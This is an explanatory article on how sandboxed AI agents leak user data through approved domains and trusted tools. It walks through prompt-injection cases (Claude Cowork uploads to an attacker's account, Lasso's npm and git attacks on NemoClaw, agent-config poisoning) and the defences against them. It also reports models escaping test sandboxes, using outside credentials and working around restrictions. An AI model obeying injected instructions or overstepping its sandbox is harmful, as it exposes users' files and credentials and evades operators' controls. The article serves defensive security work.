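# Data exfiltration from sandboxed AI agents through trusted tools and approved connections

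## Sandboxes, outbound connections and how an agent is misled

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data to someone outside the boundary meant to contain it. In ordinary computer security, the term mostly describes an intruder copying files out of a company's network. An AI agent working for a user inside a restricted environment can instead send the user's files or passwords to a stranger over a connection that the restrictions allow. The agent does this through a web address, developer tool or linked service that somebody approved because the work needed it.

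An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The program around the model gives it the user's request and a list of tools, which might include reading a file, running a command, fetching a web page or sending a message. The model writes a call to one of these tools, and the program executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that coding agents now run much of this loop with little or no human confirmation of each step.

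Two properties of the loop explain most of the trouble. First, the user's request, the contents of files and the text of web pages all reach the model as words in one long text. Second, the model's output leads to real operations on a machine, with whatever access the user has given the model.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. File limits determine which folders an agent can read and which it can change. Process limits keep it from inspecting or interfering with other programs on the same machine. Network limits govern egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox. They often use an allowlist, which permits traffic only to listed destinations. An egress proxy, a program that all outbound traffic must pass through, can enforce the list by allowing or refusing each request.

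An agent with no network access cannot send data out over the network, but it also cannot install a software library, look up current documentation or deliver finished code to a shared repository. Operators therefore permit some outbound routes, and each permitted route (a domain, a tool, a linked service) is an approved channel. These permissions tend to be broader than their purpose. In its account of the security guidance from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that permission to connect covers the whole destination, not only the operation the operator had in mind.

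Sandboxes come in three main kinds, and Anthropic happens to use all three, as it describes in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

An operating-system sandbox is the lightest kind. The agent's commands run directly on the user's computer, and the kernel (the core of the operating system, which handles every request for a file or a connection) refuses requests that a policy doesn't allow. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way on macOS and Linux. Its default policy lets the agent read files and write only inside the project folder, and denies network access. This broad read access can expose credentials (the keys, tokens and passwords that prove identity to a service), because a developer's machine often stores them in ordinary files.

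A container gives a program its own view of the filesystem and running processes but still relies on the host machine's kernel. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. The container is hardened with gVisor, and its files last only for the session. Code in the container cannot reach the user's disk because the disk is on another computer.

A virtual machine imitates an entire computer, with its own kernel, filesystem and process table. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in one. The code can see the folder the user selected and almost nothing else on the computer, and the user's credentials stay outside in the host's password store. Starting the virtual machine takes extra time and memory.

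Such detail is unusual. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a short note on Anthropic's article of the same name, Willison (2026) complained that few sandboxes come with thorough documentation, so buyers cannot judge how far to trust them.

### Breaking out and leaving by a permitted route

Data can get out of a sandbox in two ways. One is a breakout, in which a program defeats the boundary itself, usually through a software flaw or a careless configuration. Rashidi's survey describes a flaw in runc, a component that many containers rely on, which let a specially built container reach the host machine's files until the maintainers patched it. The survey also covers a benchmark whose designers planted known weaknesses in containers and found that capable models could find and exploit them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment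 through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

Newer models seem less inclined to reach outside their sandbox. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could be solved only by escaping it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The same models also said more often that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

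Data can leave a sandbox through an opening the operator made on purpose, even when the kernel, container and virtual machine all work correctly. In one case, a planted file led Claude Cowork to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's address for the product to function, so a stronger virtual machine would not have prevented the upload. Anthropic reports that across its products the standard isolation components held, and that the failures were in components it had built around them, including the proxy that decided which traffic could leave.

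The two problems also leave different evidence. A breakout tends to leave something odd for an investigator to find, such as a crashed process or a file in the wrong place. Anthropic notes that after a theft through an approved channel, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### Three descriptions of the problem

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. He assumed that ordinary access control worked, so the program saw only what the customer chose to give it. The confinement problem is how to stop a program from leaking data that it legitimately holds.

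Barring the program from calling any other program would stop all leaks, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical" because even innocent requests to the operating system can carry information. He then sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the machine. Legitimate channels are outputs that must reach the outside for the arrangement to work, such as the customer's bill. The program's owner must receive a copy of the bill to charge the customer, so a dishonest program can encode the customer's data in the figures. A strict format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To close it entirely, the customer must determine what goes on the bill, a principle Lampson named masking.

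An approved channel is like the bill in Lampson's example, but its proper contents are harder to predict. A customer can work out a bill in advance from a published price list, but nobody can work out in advance exactly what a coding agent should send to a code-hosting site, because the user has delegated that decision to the agent. Lampson's remedy, masking, is therefore only partly available. An operator can fix the destination, the account or the format of a request, but rarely its whole content. Lampson's remark about evidence still holds. Leaks are harder to notice than bad work, because wrong results give the customer something to complain about, while a program that leaks generally gives no sign.

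An agent is not usually dishonest, as Lampson's program was, so an anecdote from the timesharing company Tymshare fits it more closely. *The Confused Deputy*, published by Norm Hardy in 1988, describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

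Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the system, and could not indicate which one it was relying on for a given action. Such a program is a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority to do what they lack the authority to do themselves. His remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and carries permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which he did not have.

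An agent is a deputy in a worse position than Hardy's compiler. It holds the user's authority over files and accounts, and it takes direction from text, some of which strangers wrote. The compiler received the user's file name as a separate item, so its makers could have tracked where the name came from. A language model's input has no such separation. Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in whatever content reaches them and cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its origin, because everything ends up in a single sequence of tokens.

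Simon Willison, the software developer who wrote that article and the note on Anthropic's sandboxes, coined the term "prompt injection" for the resulting attack, in which text placed in an agent's input makes it follow someone else's instructions. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes data as commands. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to say something its maker forbids. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor, when it puts users' data at risk.

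Prompt injection can lead to data theft when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to handle its support inbox. The agent can look up customer records, read incoming mail and send replies. A stranger emails an ordinary question and adds a paragraph asking the agent to include other customers' addresses in its answer. With all three abilities, the agent may well send them. If it cannot see customer records, it may still obey the stranger, but it has no addresses to include. If it works only from notes written by the firm's staff, it never sees the stranger's paragraph. If it can only draft replies, the addresses stay in the draft until an employee reads it.

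Each removal makes the agent less useful, and for a support agent the first two would defeat the purpose. That may be why vendors have generally chosen the third. Willison lists more than fifteen products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025, in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the particular route the data took out. Those fixes don't protect people who combine tools themselves, which has become easy with connectors, the integrations that let an agent read from or act in another service. Many connectors use a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A user who adds three connectors, each for a sensible reason, can complete the trifecta without noticing.

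The rule has a gap. It assumes that the hostile instruction comes in as untrusted content, and sometimes the user supplies it.

### How an agent comes to act against its user

The most familiar way to mislead an agent is to plant text in something it reads. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A web page posing as an integration guide contained instructions in type too small for a person to notice. Google's Gemini model read the page, gathered credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by having a browser agent visit a site the attacker controlled. Reading web pages and browsing were both permitted. To stop the transfer, an operator would have had to keep the credentials out of the workspace or limit where the browser could go.

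A tool that has been checked can still deliver malicious text. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that passes every malware test and then loads a poisoned project description directly into the model's context. If such text is saved in an agent's memory or a project's standing instructions, the agent reads it again every time it starts.

When an agent installs a malicious software package during its ordinary work, the package's code runs with whatever access the sandbox allows, without having to persuade the model of anything. Anthropic treats every outside resource as a possible source of both hostile code and hostile text, and notes that the usual precautions of pinning package versions, verifying signatures and reviewing source address only the code. If a tool runs on someone else's server, its operator can also change its behaviour after the user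 has approved it.

An agent may also overstep when nobody has misled it. Rashidi cites measurements of harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.

The user can also unknowingly give the agent malicious instructions. In a controlled internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee what looked like a normal request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its setup steps included reading the file that held the employee's cloud credentials and sending the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt, and Claude completed the exfiltration in 24 of 25 runs.

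The company's model-level defences did not catch this because they check the agent's actions against the user's request. A classifier that raises an alarm when the two differ is a sensible way to detect a web page that has hijacked a task. Here the two matched, because the user's own message contained the request to send the credentials. The employee meant only to help a colleague, but the classifier had access only to the message, not to the intention behind it. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

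Sending a credentials file to an unfamiliar address seems suspicious whoever asks for it, but catching this takes a different defence, one that checks the data and the destination and ignores the requester. Anthropic similarly thinks the only defence that would work in this situation is the environment, with egress controls that block the transfer regardless of intent and file limits that keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

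The figure of 24 in 25 shows that a phishing prompt can work nearly every time. But it comes from a single prompt that a professional wrote to pass as routine, so it doesn't estimate how often phishing works against agents in general. When the team later shared the prompt on the company's internal chat, somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read that chat. The researchers then added a marker phrase to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

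### How often models resist injected instructions

Results from tests of planted instructions look far better. On Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic puts the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts along the way. Progress has been quick. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, a single very strong attack got through Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases and 100 attempts got through in 63%.

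Claude models did so well on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark that it stopped being informative. Anthropic replaced it with IPI (indirect prompt injection), a benchmark it developed with Gray Swan and British and American government institutes. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the new test has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and using graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the main results, which appear below beside the older ones.

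| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | IPI | – | 16.5% after 15 | Schneier |
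| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | IPI | – | 20.0% after 15 | Schneier |

Rates from different tests can't be compared, so the rise from 0.1% for Opus 4.7 to 0.5% for Opus 4.8 doesn't show that the newer model is less resistant to attack. Comparisons within IPI are more reliable and show a wide gap between companies, though Anthropic helped build the test. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The rate for instructions hidden in content that an agent processes, which is more relevant to exfiltration, is 3.77%.

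The columns for repeated attempts deserve more attention than the single-attempt rates. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, an attacker with *n* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The shortfall at a hundred suggests that attacks keep failing in some situations however often they are repeated, and succeed early in others. This is reassuring for the average user, but less so for anyone running an agent in one of the weak situations, because an attacker can easily plant text in many places and needs it to work only once.

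Product safeguards outside the model can lower the rates further. For a browser agent running Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that attacks succeeded 31% of the time before Anthropic's safeguards engaged. With Opus 5, in Anthropic's own software, browser attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet in use, which they are not, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. According to the same article, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Willison, writing before any of these models existed, scorned products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he called a failing grade in web security. Opus 5 does much better than that on most of these measures, but he objected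 to relying on a rate at all when the attacker chooses the input.

The trend has continued since. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. But when tested as an agent without the additional safeguards of the released products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of any model Anthropic evaluated. Those tests did not reproduce the February phishing prompt, which its sender had carefully made to look harmless, but they suggest that a model can get better at resisting injected instructions without getting better at questioning its user's requests. An employee pasted in the February prompt, so as far as Claude could tell, the request came from its user.

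## Sending data to an approved domain under the attacker's account

An operator who cannot count on the model to refuse has to limit where data can go, usually with a list of approved domains. But most services have many customers who share the same domain. Programs that use Claude through api.anthropic.com, for example, all send requests to that address, and the credential in each request determines which account receives the data. A filter that checks only the domain therefore allows requests to an attacker's account as well as the operator's.

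Attackers used this weakness before AI agents existed. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), an entry in the public ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, explains that popular web services appeal to attackers because computers on the victim's network probably use them already, firewall rules may already permit the traffic, and encryption hides its contents. The examples include the espionage group APT28, which moved stolen data to Google Drive, and thieves who took customer records out of Salesforce through its own API. MITRE has separate entries for cloud storage and code repositories. One of the two countermeasures in the main entry, a web proxy that blocks unauthorised services, does not prevent exfiltration through an authorised service.

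In those older cases, the thief generally first needed malicious software or a stolen password inside the victim's network, whereas a document containing the attacker's instructions can be enough to make an agent send the data.

### The Claude disclosures

By October 2025, code that Claude ran on claude.ai could make network requests. The default setting, labelled "Package managers only", allowed a short list of domains, mostly sites where developers download software. The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the first entry was api.anthropic.com, which is not a package manager. That domain hosts the Files API, which stores an uploaded file in the account whose API key is in the request.

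Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a demonstration in which a user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude searched the user's past chats, retrieved the previous conversation, and uploaded it to Rehberger's account with a key that the document supplied. This did not require Claude to break any of the sandbox's rules. An attacker could make several uploads of up to 30 MB each. Claude refused many versions of the document, partly because a key in plain text looked suspicious.

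Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed his ticket within an hour as out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue. He replied that it was a security vulnerability because the default network setting let the data out. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that vulnerabilities of this kind are in scope and said it had closed the ticket because of a process error.

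How the fault is classified affects the choice of remedy. If the problem is that Claude can be tricked, the remedy is better training or supervision by the user. Anthropic's documentation at the time advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. If the problem is the network configuration, an engineer can fix it for every user at once. Rehberger suggested such a fix, in which the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

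Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 with the same vulnerability. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack that exploited it. The user in the test connected a folder of property documents and gave Claude a file disguised as a "skill", a reusable set of instructions, with PromptArmor's instructions hidden inside. Claude uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account. Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload. The test used Claude Haiku, which is less resistant to injection than Opus 4.5, but in a second test Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in the same way.

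According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw Rehberger found but had not fixed it. PromptArmor also objected to Anthropic's advice that users keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions. Anthropic was encouraging the same users to let Cowork organise their desktops, and PromptArmor agreed with Simon Willison that it is unfair to expect non-programmers to recognise suspicious actions.

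*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic was deploying updates to Cowork's virtual machine. These updates may have included the fix that Anthropic described in May, but Anthropic's account does not give a date for the fix.

### What the allowlist granted

According to Anthropic, the egress proxy checked the request's destination, found api.anthropic.com on the allowlist and let the request through without checking whose key it carried.

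The rest of the sandbox also worked as its designers intended. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Claude could read the loan estimate because the user had given it access to the folder. Keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine didn't help, because the malicious file contained the attacker's key. Most credential precautions aim to keep secrets from getting out, so they don't stop an attacker from sending one in.

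Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of domains Claude could safely contact. It now describes each entry as a grant of capability, meaning that allowing a domain also allows every function reachable there. The entry for Anthropic's own API therefore allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account, a much broader capability than Hardy's single-file tokens.

The risk of broad allowlist entries was known for third-party domains. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that the network filter restricts domains but does not otherwise inspect traffic, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data out. Docker's *Policies* gives a similar warning about github.com, directly below an example rule that allows it.

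Preset lists make it easy to approve many domains at once. Cloud tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have no internet access by default, but a user who turns it on can choose a preset of about 70 domains for software development, including github.com, google.com, azure.com and npmjs.org (OpenAI, *Agent internet access*).

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) examines four kinds of allowlist entry that the firm often encounters. The first three columns of the table below follow its analysis, and the last gives a narrower permission that would serve the same purpose.

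| Allowlist entry | Why operators add it | What an agent could send there | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| registry.npmjs.org | To install JavaScript packages | A new package containing the data, which anyone with a free account can publish | Downloads only |
| github.com | To copy code and read project files | Files in a public repository or gist (a shared snippet of text) | The company's own GitHub accounts only |
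| docs.google.com | To read the company's documents | Answers to a Google Form that the attacker created; other content through Google's programming interfaces | The company's own Google accounts only, with public forms blocked separately |
| *.amazonaws.com | To reach one storage bucket | Files in any AWS customer's bucket, including the attacker's | The exact address of the bucket |

PromptArmor sells AI risk monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the upload functions in the table are ordinary features of these services. The last row is the easiest to correct. Its asterisk matches every name that ends in amazonaws.com, and any customer of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can create a storage bucket with such a name. An operator who needs only one bucket can list that bucket's name instead.

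Restricting the type of request helps with some of the other rows. Codex users can allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which are meant for retrieving information, and block requests that submit or change it. An agent restricted this way could not publish a package or create a gist in the normal way. According to PromptArmor, it could still submit answers to a Google Form, because a link to a form can contain the answers in its address. The restriction also doesn't make a wildcard safe, because the owner of a server can read whatever an agent puts in the addresses it requests.

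PromptArmor also suggests questions to ask before adding a domain, including whether an agent could submit content to the service's API with a key supplied by an attacker. By this test, Anthropic's own API should not have been on Cowork's list without a further check.

### How the repair works

Anthropic kept its API on the approved list but limited access to one account. Each Cowork session receives its own token, which has fewer rights than the user's credentials and which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts every request to Anthropic's API and reads it unencrypted to check the credential. The proxy passes the request on only if it carries the token Anthropic issued to that machine, and rejects any other key, even a valid one.

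The proxy also blocks certain headers (lines of technical information sent with a web request) that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from another address. Anthropic does not explain the danger, but presumably an agent with a valid token could otherwise use these headers to make the servers contact an attacker's site. The virtual machine's allowlist would not apply to that traffic, because it would start from Anthropic's network.

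If PromptArmor repeated its test against the repaired version, Claude might well still follow the hidden instructions and try to upload the loan estimate. The proxy would refuse the request because it contained the attacker's key instead of the machine's token. If Claude used the machine's token, the file would go to the user's own account, where the attacker could not retrieve it.

This check runs on the user's computer because the Anthropic servers that received the file could not have identified the attack from the request alone. The attacker's key was genuine, and the Files API is meant to store files in the account that a key belongs to. Nothing in the request showed that the file came from another person's virtual machine. According to Anthropic, a request from Cowork looks to its servers like one from any other program that uses the API. Only the virtual machine has the information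 about which user the session belongs to, so either the comparison has to happen there or the machine's network has to pass that information on.

The repair has limits. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine and says that two of them would survive even if the agent took full control of the machine, because they operate outside its kernel. A proxy inside the machine is probably not one of the two. Anthropic also fixed a faulty custom proxy by adding a second one, despite its own warning about such components. It describes the repair only for Cowork, although Rehberger had first found the problem on claude.ai.

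### Account binding at other services

Cowork's proxy applies account binding, a rule that lets an agent or employee use an approved service only through the organisation's own account. Companies wanted this before they had agents, mainly to stop employees from moving work files into personal accounts. Many large services now support it.

The usual defence is to tell the server which accounts the company permits, which it didn't know in the Cowork case. The company's network proxy adds a header listing those accounts to each outgoing request, and the service refuses requests from any other account. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes such a header for business customers. It covers API keys as well as ordinary logins, so a key from an attacker's organisation would fail. The proxy must be able to decrypt traffic to insert the header. Anthropic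 also tells administrators to overwrite the header on every request, not just add it when it is missing. Otherwise a program inside the network could presumably supply its own header naming the attacker's organisation.

*Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's documentation for its Entra access-control products, lists equivalent headers for ChatGPT, GitHub, Google Workspace, Slack and Dropbox. Microsoft has a separate mechanism for its own services.

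For code hosting, GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) says that GitHub's header applies to web pages, the programming interface and git, the tool developers use to transfer code. A company can name up to 20 of its GitHub enterprises in the header. The feature is available only to organisations with Enterprise Managed Users, which are accounts that the organisation controls. GitHub also offers a version of its service that gives each customer a separate subdomain of GHE.com. An ordinary allowlist can then distinguish the company's code from everyone else's by domain, as long as it doesn't also include github.com.

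Google Cloud presents its restriction as a defence against exfiltration through phishing or insiders. In one variant from Google Cloud's *Examples of organization restrictions*, the proxy adds the header only to requests that upload or change something, so people can read from any organisation's storage but write only to their own. This suits agents well, because an agent could download a public dataset without gaining permission to send files to the dataset's owner. However, the address of a read request can also carry data, so the variant has the same gap as a rule that permits only GET requests.

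Cloud storage also needs a check on who owns the bucket. AWS distinguishes two ways data can leave a company's network. In one, somebody brings personal credentials into the network and copies data to a personal bucket, much as the Cowork attack used the attacker's key. In the other, the owner of an outside bucket sets it to accept uploads from the company's credentials. The request then uses a legitimate company identity, so a rule that checks only identity would allow it. AWS therefore gives an example policy that allows a request only when the identity and the bucket both belong to the organisation.

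Such a policy needs exceptions because some AWS services keep their own files in buckets that Amazon owns, and business partners may need to exchange data. For a partner's bucket, AWS recommends naming the partner's account as well as the bucket, because if the partner deletes the bucket, a stranger could create another with the same name. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* calls these controls coarse-grained and says they do not replace detailed permissions for each user and resource.

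### Where account binding fails

Binding by header works only on traffic that passes through the company's proxy, as Anthropic notes in its instructions for government customers. AWS's policy likewise governs only requests that travel through a particular gateway in the company's network. These limits matter for agents that run on a vendor's servers, because their traffic may never pass through the customer's network. Rehberger's demonstration, for example, ran in a container hosted by Anthropic. Setting up the header on the office network would not have protected a customer there, and only Anthropic could have bound the container to the user's account.

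A service may also apply the account check to only part of what it offers. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* tells administrators to add the header only to requests for chatgpt.com. This leaves out the separate address where programs use OpenAI's models with an API key, the counterpart of the route that the attackers used at Anthropic. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in, which leaves no account to check, so OpenAI tells administrators to block the web address for logged-out use. OpenAI's desktop and mobile apps reject the certificates that a company's proxy needs to open encrypted traffic, unless the company configures each device to accept them.

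Public forms raise the same problem as logged-out use, because an agent can submit data to a stranger's form without an account if the form accepts answers from anyone. The Google Workspace header only limits which accounts people can use, so it doesn't stop these anonymous submissions. To prevent them, an operator has to block forms separately or leave docs.google.com off the list of approved domains.

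Even when an agent is bound to its user's own account on an approved service, it can leak data by putting a confidential file in a public repository or sharing a document with an outsider. To prevent this, an operator has to restrict what the agent can do within the account. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a restriction for Claude Code on the web, where a proxy verifies the agent's limited credential and checks, for example, that the agent is sending code only to the branch configured for the task.

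Other services offer companies no account controls, and many small websites never will. Package registries are a difficult case because coding agents need them constantly and they exist to distribute files to strangers. Microsoft's list of headers has no entry for npm, though the list is not exhaustive. Without such a header, an operator can still allow downloads and block publishing, which is enough for most agents because few need to publish packages.

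## Sending data out with trusted developer tools

Blocking publication at a package registry stops an agent from uploading data there, but downloading packages is also risky. A package is a bundle of code that somebody else wrote, and a package manager fetches it along with the other packages it needs. When npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, installs a package, it automatically runs any install script the package contains. The script has the same access as the agent, whether or not the model has read it.

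Almost all modern software depends on such packages. Using data from dozens of organisations, the security firm Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting the packages' own dependencies (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). Usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer first.

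Version-control tools can send data out of the sandbox. Git records the history of a project and sends changes to a site such as GitHub, where colleagues or the public can see them. An agent often finishes a task by opening a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to a project. Git sends a file of passwords the same way it sends a finished program, and a pull request can go to a stranger's project. An attacker who gets code into a sandbox through the package manager can therefore use the version-control tool to get data out.

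### Rules that tie a domain to a program

NVIDIA tried to narrow these routes in NemoClaw, its software for running the always-on personal agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox. A component called OpenShell enforces a policy that specifies which programs may contact each domain, whereas an ordinary allowlist specifies only the domains. The default policy let git and gh, GitHub's command-line tool, contact github.com. A general-purpose download program couldn't reach github.com unless the operator added it to the entry.

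A rule that lets only certain programs reach each domain is stricter than the domain lists in the previous section, because malware that brings its own program for sending files cannot use the entry that lets git reach GitHub. But the rule checks only which program makes the connection, so a malicious script can start git. Git then connects with its own permission on the script's behalf, which makes it a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler. The rule is weaker still for node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Node executes whatever code it receives, so allowing it to reach a domain in effect allows every JavaScript program in the sandbox to reach it.

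### Lasso's two attacks on NemoClaw

*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026), an April report for the security firm Lasso, describes two attacks that used only connections the policy permitted.

In the first attack, a user asked OpenClaw to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from a GitHub project that Lasso had created. OpenClaw copied the project and followed its installation instructions, which ran a script Lasso had put there. The script opened a pull request that sent Lasso's project a copy of OpenClaw's settings file, where the agent kept its credentials and API keys in plain text. The script included Lasso's own GitHub token, so the attack would work even on a user who had never set one up. As in the Cowork attack, the attacker supplied the credential along with the malicious material, so account binding would have blocked the upload.

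Two defences caught an early version of this attack. GitHub detected Lasso's token in the published script and revoked it, and OpenClaw flagged the script as malicious and refused to run it. Lasso then disguised the token, and neither defence detected it. OpenClaw flagged the new script only after running it, when the settings file was already in the pull request. A late warning still lets the user cancel stolen keys, but it cannot undo the leak of a private document.

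In the second attack, a user asked for help with an npm package that Lasso had published. The package's install script copied itself to another folder and set up a scheduled job in OpenClaw, so deleting the package would not have removed the script. The script tested which programs could reach which domains and found that node could contact the chat service Discord. It then sent recent lines of the sandbox's command history to Lasso's Discord server, and OpenClaw raised no alert. Pearl notes that the script could have sent keys and settings the same way.

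The script also added a line to SOUL.md, the file of instructions that shapes how OpenClaw behaves in every session. Lasso calls this agent configuration poisoning. An attacker could use it to make the agent prefer the attacker's packages or reassure the user that nothing is wrong. Removing the malicious program would leave the altered instructions in place, so anyone cleaning up after such an attack also has to restore the agent's instruction files, saved memories and skills.

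Making those files read-only for the agent would prevent the change. In an interview for TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, Pearl acknowledged that many users want to tell their agent to update its own instructions. Making them do this outside the sandbox is safer but clumsier. In *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*, Underhill (2026) recommends file-integrity monitoring, which would at least alert the user that something had edited the file.

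The programming agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a related weakness. In *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, the security firm Mindgard reported in February 2026 that a user who approves a project folder also approves every later change to its files, whoever makes it. All three companies closed Mindgard's reports without treating the behaviour as a bug.

### How much the test setup matters

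Lasso tested an early alpha version of NemoClaw and made four changes to it by hand:

- It added OpenAI's API address to the allowlist, because OpenClaw could not otherwise reach the model it was using.
- It allowed node to contact Discord. The default policy listed Discord but named no program that could use it.
- It allowed node to contact the npm registry, because the default entry pointed to the wrong location for the program.
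- It installed gh, which the default policy permitted but the sandbox did not include.

Two of these changes opened the routes the attacks used to send data out. The first attack used gh, and the second sent data from node to Discord. So neither demonstration shows that the alpha leaked data exactly as NVIDIA shipped it, and Pearl's repeated references to the "default configuration" are a little too strong.

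The attacks do show what would happen in a version that worked as intended, because each change either made a listed service usable or supplied a tool that the policy already allowed. Pearl says NVIDIA has since resolved three of the four gaps and has an open ticket for the other. In later versions, the default policy for Discord includes node, so turning on the Discord integration makes the second attack's route for sending data out available without any editing. The first attack may not have needed gh, because the policy already let git contact GitHub and git can upload files by itself.

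### The dispute with NVIDIA

NVIDIA told Lasso that the report fell outside the scope of its disclosure programme. It said that NemoClaw provides sandboxes "to limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios" and that Lasso had described such a scenario. Lasso replied that the sandbox had not limited the impact of its attacks, because they had sent the credentials out through a program the policy permitted.

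NVIDIA is right that the sandbox protected the computer outside it. Pearl told TechTalks that without the isolation, the same attack would have reached the host's files, including login keys, cloud credentials and browser cookies. But the isolation did not protect the file Lasso took, because that file was inside the sandbox, which had a permitted route to a public website. The disagreement resembles the one over Rehberger's first report to Anthropic, which the company initially closed as out of scope. Pearl asks vendors to state what their sandboxes do not protect against, which would help buyers whichever side is right about the scope.

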